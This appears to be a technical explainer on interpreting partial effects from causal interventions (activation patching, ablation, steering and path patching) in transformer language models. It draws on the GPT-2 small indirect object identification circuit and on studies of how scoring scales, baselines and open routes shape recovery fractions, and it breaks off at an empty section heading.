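# Interpreting partial effects from causal interventions on model internals

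## What a partial effect is and how it is measured

In a causal intervention on a neural network, researchers change a value inside the network while it processes an input, then measure how the output changes. They may remove a part of the network, replace the part's value with the one it takes on another input, or push an internal state along a chosen direction. Such experiments are a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and its possible uses in AI safety.

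An intervention has a partial effect when it moves the behaviour in the expected direction but only some of the way, which happens often. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports swaps of internal states in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models over a range of language tasks. On some tasks the swap restored the right answer almost every time in several models, on others it never did in any model, and on a third group it did some of the time in at least some models. These intermediate results are harder to interpret because very different internal arrangements can produce the same success rate.

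### The parts of a transformer

Most of these experiments use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The stream starts as the token's embedding, the vector that stands for that token and its position. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added.

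Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, gathers information from the positions with high weights, and adds it to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add together.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. Each layer passes the stream at that position through a bank of neurons (3,072 in the small model used below) and adds the result to the stream. Since heads and MLP layers take their input only from the stream, information travels between layers and positions only through it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. Heads, MLP layers and single neurons are all "components", meaning parts on which a researcher can intervene.

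Before each layer, and once more before the output, the model normalises the vector by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread. A final matrix, the unembedding, then turns the vector into one number per token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Because of the normalisation, the amount each component adds to a logit depends a little on the size of all the other contributions. Researchers mostly treat the rescaling as a constant. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their analysis, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, defend a similar shortcut by arguing that the scale varies little between examples.

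A logit is therefore close to a sum of many terms, and intervening on one component directly changes one of them. So it would be surprising if a single component produced the full effect.

### Three interventions on one pair of prompts

In one example, the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the natural next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the natural next word. The two prompts have the same length, grammar and pair of names, and differ only in who gives the drink.

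The two prompts are deliberately similar. For either one, the model also has to register that the text is English and that a name should come next. Components that do those jobs take much the same values on both prompts, so swapping their values between runs changes little. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that a swap can only find components that deal with the difference between the two prompts.

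Researchers commonly score the model's answer by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This equals the logarithm of the odds of "Mary" against "John". If the clean prompt scores +4 and the corrupted prompt −4, the model gives "Mary" about 55 times the probability of "John" on the clean prompt, and the reverse on the corrupted prompt.

Ablation needs only the clean prompt. The researcher runs the model, replaces one component's output with a value meant to carry no information about the input, lets the later layers compute as usual, and records the new score. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's output on an unrelated input. If the score drops from +4 to +1, the component mattered, but the drop doesn't show which of the many things it may encode was important.

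Patching replaces a value with its counterpart from the other prompt, and it comes in two directions. Denoising takes three runs:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the component's output.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and note the score, −4.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with the saved clean value in place of the component's own, and see how far the score rises towards +4.

In noising, the researcher does the reverse, putting the corrupted value into a clean run and measuring how far the score falls from +4 towards −4. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether the clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. Neither result implies the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives an example with several redundant components, where patching any one of them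 flips the answer but ablating any one does not.

Steering adds a vector to a state instead of replacing the state. The researcher records the residual stream at one layer and position in the clean and corrupted runs, then subtracts the corrupted state from the clean one to get the steering vector. In a new corrupted run, she multiplies the vector by a number she chooses, called the dose, and adds it at the same place. For this pair, a dose of 1 turns the corrupted state into exactly the clean state, so steering has the same effect as patching the whole state. The effects differ when she averages the differences over many pairs and applies the result to prompts outside that set. The averaged vector doesn't fit any single prompt exactly, and there is no natural choice of dose.

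### From scores to fractions

The total effect is the change in the score when the whole input switches from one prompt to the other. Here it is 4 − (−4) = 8. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that asks how much of a cause's effect runs through a given intermediate variable. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use it to restate patching in that branch's terms. Dividing the change from an intervention by the total effect gives the recovery fraction. For denoising:

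recovery fraction = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

If the patch raises the score from −4 to 0, the recovery fraction is (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 50%. For noising, the numerator is the clean score minus the patched score, so a fall from +4 to 0 is also 50%. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the two directions measure different quantities, so the same component can have quite different fractions under denoising and noising.

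A fraction of 1 means that the patch changed the score as much as switching the entire input, and 0 means that the score did not change. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, note that the value typically lies between 0 and 1. It can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if the patch moves the score in the wrong direction. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which applies the same formula to a model that reads values off bar charts, does not clip these values to that range.

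A patch that replaces the whole state after the last layer, at the position where the model makes its prediction, must give a recovery of exactly 1, because nothing from the corrupted run can still reach the output. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses this patch to check its experimental code and gets 1.000 with no variation. Recovery is informative for patches earlier in the network, where other information can still reach the output.

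Published fractions are nearly always averages, so a different set of prompt pairs may give a different fraction for the same component. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explicitly treats a recovery claim as a claim about a chosen population of prompt pairs and interventions.

The direct effect of a component is what its output adds to the answer's score without passing through later components. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can estimate this effect by multiplying the component's output by the unembedding vectors of the two names. If the output adds 1.5 to the logit of "Mary" and subtracts 0.5 from that of "John", the direct effect is 2. A component with zero direct effect can still matter a great deal by changing what later heads attend to.

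The other measure is interchange accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines for testing a hypothesis about the algorithm a model implements. For the present task, the hypothesis might be that the model finds the repeated name, then answers with the other one. It also includes a claim about location, for instance that the stream at a certain layer holds the variable "which name is repeated". The researcher takes two inputs, patches the activation at that location from one run into the other, makes the same substitution in the hypothesised algorithm, and compares the model's output with the algorithm's. Interchange accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two outputs agree.

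Interchange accuracy counts each pair as a hit or a miss, so it can differ sharply from the recovery fraction. With scores of +4 and −4, a patch that moves every pair 49% of the way has an interchange accuracy of zero, and one that moves every pair 51% of the way has an interchange accuracy of 100%. One of Makelov and colleagues' patches, along a single direction inside an MLP layer, cut the logit difference by 46.7% on average but flipped the answer in only 4.2% of cases. (They divide by the clean score, so 100% marks a tie between the names; if the two prompts have mirror-image scores, 46.7% is a recovery fraction of about 23%.) They still prefer the graded measure because several components often contribute to one signal, and a component that consistently moves the score about halfway to a tie is worth noting even though it would take perhaps three like it to change the prediction reliably.

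### The running example: indirect object identification

The Mary-and-John sentence is an example of a task called indirect object identification, and much of the evidence on partial effects comes from one study of this task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task but counts only 79.7% of its prompts as correct, presumably because the right name there has to score higher than every other token,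 not just the other name.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the network responsible for most of its performance on a task. This circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. They searched for it by working backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching, which replaces a head's value only along chosen routes to isolate its effect on a chosen target. (Their "direct" routes may pass through later MLP layers but not later heads, so their direct effect is slightly broader than the strict one.) The table shows the circuit's layout for the clean prompt above. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

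| Group | Heads | Position | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | copy information about "John" onto the following word |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction Heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | produce a similar signal by way of the Previous Token Heads |
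| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last word | collect the signal from the second "John" and steer the Name Mover Heads away from that name |
| Name Mover Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last word | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | the last word | attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the last word | take over the copying if the Name Mover Heads are missing |

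The circuit detects the repeated name, suppresses it, and copies the remaining name. Only the groups in the last three rows write the answer. The S-Inhibition Heads affect the score almost entirely by redirecting the Name Mover Heads' attention, so they have a large influence on it but little direct effect. The account covers only attention heads because Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP layers in their main experiments.

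Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider this circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. Wang and colleagues found it by hand, tested heads both individually and in groups, and used several kinds of evidence to establish what each group does. When a new method gives an unexpected fraction for one of these heads, researchers can compare it with this independent description.

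The study also contains a partial effect with a clear explanation. The S-Inhibition Heads pass on two signals about the repeated name, which name it is and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that inverted one or both signals, and patched the four heads' outputs from those prompts into the normal run. The score fell from 3.55 to 1.77 with only the name signal inverted, to −0.99 with only the position signal inverted, and to −3.16 with both inverted.

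Exchanging the roles of the two names throughout the input should bring the score to about −3.55, because the result is another prompt of the same kind. The total effect is then about 7.1, and the three patches produce roughly 95%, 64% and 25% of it. The two signals are nearly additive. A formula that adds or subtracts 2.31 points for position and 0.99 for the name fits all the measured scores with a mean error of 7% of the starting score. Nearly all of the relevant information passes through these heads, and the 64% patch fell short of the total effect because it changed only one of the two signals. Someone who had seen only that result might have wrongly concluded that the heads account for two thirds of the effect and looked for the rest elsewhere.

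### One fraction, several causes

Suppose a noising experiment on 100 prompt pairs lowers the average score from +4 to 0, which is a 50% effect because a full effect would lower it to −4. The component may contribute four of these eight points, with another component contributing the other four. It may contribute all eight, with later parts of the network compensating for its loss by adding four back. Or it may contribute all eight on 50 of the pairs, where the score falls to −4, and nothing on the other 50, where the score stays at +4.

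The differences matter to anyone who wants to act on the result, for example to switch a behaviour off. In the first case, they still have to find a second component. In the second, they also have to remove the compensation. In the third, the intervention already works, but only on one kind of input, and they still have to find out which kind.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four ways a patching result can mislead: the patch may change correlated variables together, it may create internal states that the model would not normally produce, several circuits may produce the same behaviour, or the dataset may be too narrow. Partial effects have more possible causes than these four.

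- The score may respond unevenly to changes inside the model, or the baseline may be a poor one; a patch that merely ruins the model's knowledge of both names also brings the logit difference to 0, and so earns 50%.
- Information may still reach the output by routes that the intervention leaves open.
- Backup components may make up for part of what an ablation removes.
- A counterweight may have opposed the component all along, so that removing the component also ends the opposition and the net loss looks small.
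- The component's effect may depend on the state of other components, in which case separate effects do not add up to the joint one.
- The patch may cover a subspace, that is, a set of directions within the internal state, that holds too little of the relevant information or too much besides.
- The patched state may be one that no natural input produces, and later layers may respond to it abnormally.
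- The explanation may be right for some inputs and wrong for others, with the average somewhere in between.
- In a steering experiment, the dose may be too weak for the full effect, or strong enough to damage the model's output.

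## How the score and the baseline change the fraction

A recovery fraction depends on the scale of the score, its two endpoints, and the value that replaces the component's original value. Changing any of these can turn 50% into 100% or 0%, even if the model stays the same.

### One patch on three scales

In the Mary-and-John example, the logit difference is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. Suppose noising one component lowers the clean score to +2. Measured by logit difference, the patch has caused 2 of the 8 points, or 25%. If "Mary" and "John" are the only likely answers, the probability of "Mary" is 98.2% on the clean prompt, 1.8% on the corrupted prompt and 88.1% after the patch. Measured by probability, the patch has caused 10.1 of the 96.4 percentage points, or about 10.5%. Measured by answer flips, the effect is 0%, because the model still answers "Mary".

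| Scale | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Noising fraction | Fraction if denoising had ended at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | +4 | −4 | +2 | 25% | 75% |
| Probability of "Mary" | 98.2% | 1.8% | 88.1% | 10.5% | 89.5% |
| Answer is "Mary" | yes | no | yes | 0% | 100% |

Probability and flips shrink changes near the endpoints but magnify changes near the tie, as the last column shows. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Components add to logits, so the same contribution changes the logit difference by the same amount wherever the run started. When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

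Counting flips also assigns credit arbitrarily when several components contribute to the answer. If a corrupted run scores −4 and four components each add 2 points, none of them flips the answer alone. If a researcher patches them in one after another, the third gets all the credit, whichever one it is.

As already mentioned, a patch that merely damages the model also gets a positive score under the logit difference. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow if-then rules in a prompt, reports the rate of answer flips alongside the recovery fraction, and counts a flip only if the two permitted answers together still have at least 30% of the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a simpler check, which is to look at each answer's logit separately.

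### Floors, ceilings and values above 100%

A probability can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda denoised every attention head in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task and looked for heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Head 11.10, a Negative Name Mover Head, should have lowered the probability of the right name, but that probability was only 0.03 to begin with in the corrupted run. The head's effect of −0.022 didn't reach the cut-off of −0.027, so the probability metric didn't detect it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005 and the metric detected neither of the Negative Name Mover Heads, though the logit difference still detected both.

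Log-probability has a ceiling, so it hardly rises once the right answer is the model's top guess, even if the logits keep moving apart.

Faithfulness, the recovery fraction's counterpart for whole circuits, can also fall below 0 or exceed 1. To measure it, researchers keep the circuit, replace everything else in the model, and compute how much of the full model's score remains. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. A value above 1 means that the circuit outscores the full model, which can happen when it leaves out components that oppose the answer. A negative value means that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that four of the 59 circuits found with one common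 search method scored zero or less on the same kind of data used to find them.

Extreme values can also come from small denominators. Suppose a patch changes the score by 4 points on one prompt pair, where the total effect is 8, and by 1 point on another, where the total effect is 0.1. Dividing the average change by the average total effect gives 5/8.1, or 62%. Averaging the two fractions, 50% and 1,000%, gives 525%. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small denominators, which in one task left 229 of 256. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* checks that no total effect is below one millionth. This prevents division by zero, but a pair with a total effect of 0.01 would pass and could still dominate an average. Dropping pairs with small total effects is safer, though the result covers only pairs whose two prompts produce clearly different scores.

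### What the replacement value removes and adds

No value of a component's output means "absent", so every ablation has to replace the output with some other value. Replacing it with zero removes everything the component wrote, including the part it writes on every input. Replacing it with an average over similar prompts keeps that constant part and removes only what varies. Resampling replaces it with the component's output on another randomly chosen prompt, which also keeps the constant part but adds information specific to that other prompt.

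The right baseline depends on what counts as the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of a given length. Resampling that connection therefore changes nothing, but zeroing it breaks the program. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit and given three automatic search methods lower scores for missing it. Those methods used resampling, and all three scored perfectly when Miller and colleagues compared their results with the circuit that is correct under resampling.

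In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson argue that the best replacement for a component's output is the constant a* that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's, averaged over the task's prompts. They call this method optimal ablation, and use it to measure how well the model could have done without the component. They distinguish two ways an ablation does harm. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion reflects the component's importance.

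Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the component's output, and let a* be the constant that minimizes it. Of all replacements that carry no information about the input, a* gives the lowest expected loss. Any other such replacement amounts to drawing a at random, independently of the input. Its expected loss is an average of g(a) over the draws, which can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). Since a* carries no information about the input either, any extra loss under another method must come from spoofing.

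Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, measuring loss by the KL divergence between the full output distributions of the ablated and intact models. For the median head or MLP layer, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So by their argument, between two thirds and nine tenths of the importance that the other three methods assign to a typical component is spoofing. Patching from a matched prompt with different names came much closer to optimal ablation, whose loss was 88.9% of the loss under patching.

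Li and Janson also compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand with circuits from an automatic search. Under the other ablation methods, the search found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, assuming that careful manual work had already found the components that matter.

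Optimal ablation will assign close to zero importance to a component that signals "a name comes next", because the component writes much the same thing on every prompt in this task and a constant can reproduce its output. Someone who wants to count that job as part of the behaviour needs zero ablation, despite the spoofing. Optimal ablation also requires fitting the constant by gradient descent for each set of prompts, whereas patching from a matched prompt needs no fitting.

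### Noise or a different word

The corrupted prompt is also a baseline. Early studies of how models recall facts created it by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, noise made the peak effect of the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as word replacement did. In GPT-J, word replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks, so noise doesn't inflate every effect.

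Zhang and Nanda's clearest case involves the S-Inhibition Heads, which direct the Name Mover Heads' attention. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' clean outputs recovered 104% of the logit difference after word replacement, but 49% after noise. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After noise, they divided it between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), and restoring the S-Inhibition Heads did not bring back the normal pattern. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training. A researcher who had used only noise would probably have looked for another set of heads to explain the half that was not recovered.

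They recommended word replacement wherever a suitable word exists, and Heimersheim and Nanda wrote a year later that noise had largely fallen out of use. For factual recall, Li and Janson suggest instead replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant. With this constant, restoring a block of five attention layers in GPT-2 XL recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with noise. The average recovery for blocks in the middle of the network, which probably matter little, fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

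### How far faithfulness scores move

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and varied the test.

- Ablating individual connections between components, instead of whole outputs, raised the score.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating at every word position, instead of only where the circuit has no role, lowered the score.
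- Computing the average from more prompts raised it.
- Taking a percentage for each prompt before averaging raised it.

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to what the circuit's discoverers had proposed, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median well over 100%. Scores for single prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, so the average also hid large differences between inputs. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

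Later work shows that the choice of replacement value affects some tests much more than others. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, identified the components behind individual predictions in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. Removing them changed the prediction in 81%, 74% and 75% of cases under zero, mean and resample ablation. Keeping them and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases. The replacement value matters far more in the second test because nearly the whole model is replaced. Oskin adds that zero ablation does best on this test because it also deletes everything that was pushing against the answer, not because of anything in the circuit.

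Removal tests also agree well in other models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits for six tasks from five models and found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families, but 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five families the average activations are almost zero, so the two ablations insert nearly the same value. In GPT-2 the averages are often far from zero. Much of the evidence on ablation methods comes from GPT-2, so it may exaggerate how much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters in other models. This concern applies less to resampling, which inserts another prompt's information in any model.

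The replacement value also affects which circuit looks best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from the same search method. For one widely used search method, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 24.4% of pairs under resampling and in 46.2% under mean replacement, close to the 50% expected by chance. Search results are also sensitive to such choices. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing the replacement value and the way of averaging scores produced a different circuit from the typical one. Only 8.6% of the connections in either circuit were in both.

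### Circuit size depends on the target

Researchers often ask how many connections a circuit needs to reach a target faithfulness. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, shows that the chosen target can determine which of two models looks simpler. Elimadi fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 small, one normally and one to withstand small adversarial changes to its input embeddings. Both still solved more than 99% of the indirect object prompts. The table gives the first tested circuit size, out of 32,491 connections, that reached each target.

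| Faithfulness target | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the standard model needs a smaller circuit than the robust model. At 95%, it needs one eight times as large as the robust model's, covering about half of the standard model's connections. The 70% difference is a single step on the grid of tested sizes, so the true sizes could be close. The 95% difference is three steps, and the robust models also needed fewer connections in every other comparison at that target, including one with different training text. Elimadi does not count anything below 85% as a circuit, but that cut-off is also a choice.

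Adding connections to a circuit doesn't always make it more faithful. In one example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), unfaithfulness (lower is better) was 0.267 with 31 connections but rose to around 80 in a larger circuit. A result from a single circuit size can therefore be unusually good or bad, so a curve over many sizes is more informative.

### What to report with a fraction

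A reader can interpret a fraction only if the report of it includes five things:

- **The scale.** A second scale helps. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives the logit difference and the log-probability of each answer, so a reader can see whether the right answer gained or the wrong one lost.
- **Both endpoints, as raw scores.** Half of 8 points is stronger evidence than half of 0.2. The order of averaging and dividing belongs here, as does the number of pairs dropped.
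- **The replacement value.** This includes the prompts behind any average, the positions replaced, and whether the ablation covered whole components or single connections.
- **The prompt distribution, including what differs within each pair.** When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they missed most of the Name Mover Heads. When they changed the first two names, almost every method found all three.
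- **An interval.** Oskin compared two ways of choosing equally large sets of components to keep. On 28 predictions, one preserved the answer in 54% of cases and the other in 32%. On 150 predictions the order reversed, to 60% and 65%. The 95% interval around each figure was about ±19 points in the small sample and ±8 in the large one.

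## Information that travels by routes the intervention leaves open

If a patch recovers half of the total effect, and neither the scale nor the baseline explains why, the patched site often carries only half of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The other half reaches the output by a route that the patch doesn't affect.

### Complete and partial cuts

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, describe such cases with the idea of a cut. A cut is a set of sites through which everything that differs between the two runs must pass on its way to the output. Once the states at a cut are fixed, the output depends only on things that the two runs share, such as the model's weights and the numbering of the positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz call two kinds of cut complete:

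- the residual stream at every position after one layer, if the two prompts have the same length and their words line up
- the residual stream after the last layer at the final position

Patching a complete cut gives exactly the total effect. After denoising, the states at the cut match those of the clean run. Those states, together with what the runs share, determine everything later, so the model produces the clean output. In the Mary-and-John example, the score goes from −4 to +4 regardless of what the model has learned.

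A partial cut covers only some of the positions in a layer, so differences can pass through the other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on pairs of movie reviews that differ in two words, an adjective and a verb. They measured the log odds of the verdict "terrible" against "great". Patching all positions after an early layer changed the log odds by the total effect, while patching either word alone changed them by about half as much. With a new adjective and the old verb, the model is processing a mixed review, so the smaller effect doesn't require anything in the model to compensate or malfunction.

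A partial cut can also produce more than 100% of the total effect. In Pythia-410m, patching both words moved the score by 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. Some positions then held states from one review and some from the other, and this mixture moved the score further than the real second review did. This happened in only one of the seven models tested, but it means the fraction for a partial cut isn't always a share of a fixed total.

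Some complete recoveries are uninformative about the model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave models lists of sentences with arbitrary labels, for example "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and then a new sentence to label. Exchanging the two labels throughout the list moved Qwen3-4B's margin by 7.18 points. The margin is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, so its units match the logit difference. Gao and Gao then patched the attention keys and values at the label words. An attention head matches against keys to determine where it attends, and it copies the values from there. Patching both in every layer reproduced the full 7.18 points.

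Patching the labels' keys and values at every layer must make the states of all other words match those in the other prompt. These words are the same in both prompts, so their states match before the first layer. If they match before any given layer, they also match after it, because the patch ensures that attention receives the same keys and values. This is true even for a transformer with random weights, so the result doesn't show where a trained model handles the labels. Only patches restricted to some layers, or to keys or values alone, show that.

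### Where the open routes run

One open route is the skip connection, which carries the residual stream around a layer. Patching the output of a head or an MLP layer changes only what that component adds to the stream, so later layers still receive everything that earlier layers added.

Other heads provide more routes, because several can pass on the same signal. When Gao and Gao replaced the new sentence with one of the other class, the margin in Qwen3-4B fell by 1.33. Patching heads 22.10 and 23.26 produced 40% of that change, while patching all the attention outputs in layers 21–29 produced 83%.

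Information also travels through other token positions, as in the movie reviews, and moves between positions from layer to layer. The Mary-and-John prompts differ only in the second name, so before the first layer, all the information that distinguishes them is at that position. The S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8 then carry the signal about the repeated name to the last word. Patching the second name's position after layer 8 can't change what those heads have already carried.

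Gao and Gao measured this timing in Llama-3.2-3B. They replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class and kept its label, which lowered the margin by 0.23. They then patched the keys and values at the label words, one group of layers at a time. Patching layers 0–6 produced 0.02 of the drop, layers 7–13 and 14–20 produced 0.15 each, and layers 21–27 produced 0.04. In the early layers the model has not yet written the sentence's class at the label word, and by the late layers other positions have already read it. The four effects sum to 0.36, more than the full drop of 0.23, so they overlap and can't be read as separate shares.

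### How path patching isolates a route

In their path patching experiments, Wang and colleagues measured how one head (the sender) affects a later component (the receiver) in three steps:

1. Run the clean and the corrupted prompt and save the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the clean prompt with the sender's corrupted output, holding all other heads at their clean outputs but letting the MLP layers recompute. Save the value that the receiver would now take.
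3. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only the receiver to that saved value, and measure the score.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) uses a stricter method that restores all later components to their original values, leaving only the direct effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching can't distinguish. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching the direct route from A to the output changes the score only in the second arrangement.

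Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. For an input x, the output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times in this formula, once for each route: through both layers, through only the second, through only the first, and through neither. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat these as four separate inputs, so a researcher can give the corrupted input to some routes and the clean input to the others.

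Suppose each layer copies what it receives, and x is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. The output is then 4x, because each of the four routes contributes x. Denoising the first layer's output restores the clean value on the two routes that pass through it, which raises the output from 0 to 2. The recovery fraction is 50% because the other two routes bypass the layer.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test an established explanation of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence (after "A B … A", predict "B"). According to that explanation, a first-layer head marks each token with the one before it, and a second-layer induction head uses the mark to find what followed "A" last time. In a small two-layer transformer, they kept the original text on the routes in the explanation and fed unrelated text into the induction heads by all other routes. On their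 scale, 100% means the loss on every token stays the same, and 0% means the explanation does no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter.

| Routes that keep the original text | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Those in the standard explanation | 28.2% |
| Also routes for the same tokens through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also routes from up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also routes that let one head repeat earlier tokens regardless of what preceded them | 73.5% |

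The first addition to the original explanation is a typical open route. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so the induction heads receive a token's identity through those heads as well as through the skip connection. The original explanation included real parts of the mechanism but omitted some of the routes between them.

Freezing later components can also show that a route is less specific than it seems. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines cases in which a suggestion in the prompt changes a model's answer. Patching three heads that attend to the suggestion reversed 17 of 76 such changes. Patching three random heads from the circuit's layers reversed 10, but only 3 when a set of later heads was frozen. Those later heads therefore pass on the effects of many heads, so showing that one head acts through them doesn't distinguish it from the others.

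### Many small shares

When information travels by enough parallel routes, intervening on any single component has only a small effect. Heimersheim and Nanda report, however, that most patching effects add up when measured in logits.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) provides an early test in its study of gender bias in GPT-2 models. The effect of changing the attention weights of all heads at once nearly equaled the sum of the effects of changing each head separately, with differences of 0.7% to 11.3% across models. For neurons, the joint effect and the sum differed widely. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0 and the joint effect was 112.3.

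Part of that gap may come from measuring effects as the relative change in a ratio of two probabilities. Contributions that add in logits multiply in such a ratio. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, for an effect of 3. This problem affected the head experiment less because the ratio changed by only about 25% in GPT-2 small.

The number of components that contribute to a behaviour depends on the task. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) found a set of 38 heads, out of 672, that reaches 89% accuracy on its own, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a model tends to choose an option by its name even when another option fits the description. The ten heads that contribute most to this preference account for 29% of the summed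 positive effect, and the top twenty for 44%. Ablating only the top ten would identify real causes of the behaviour but leave most of them in place.

### The in-context learning circuit

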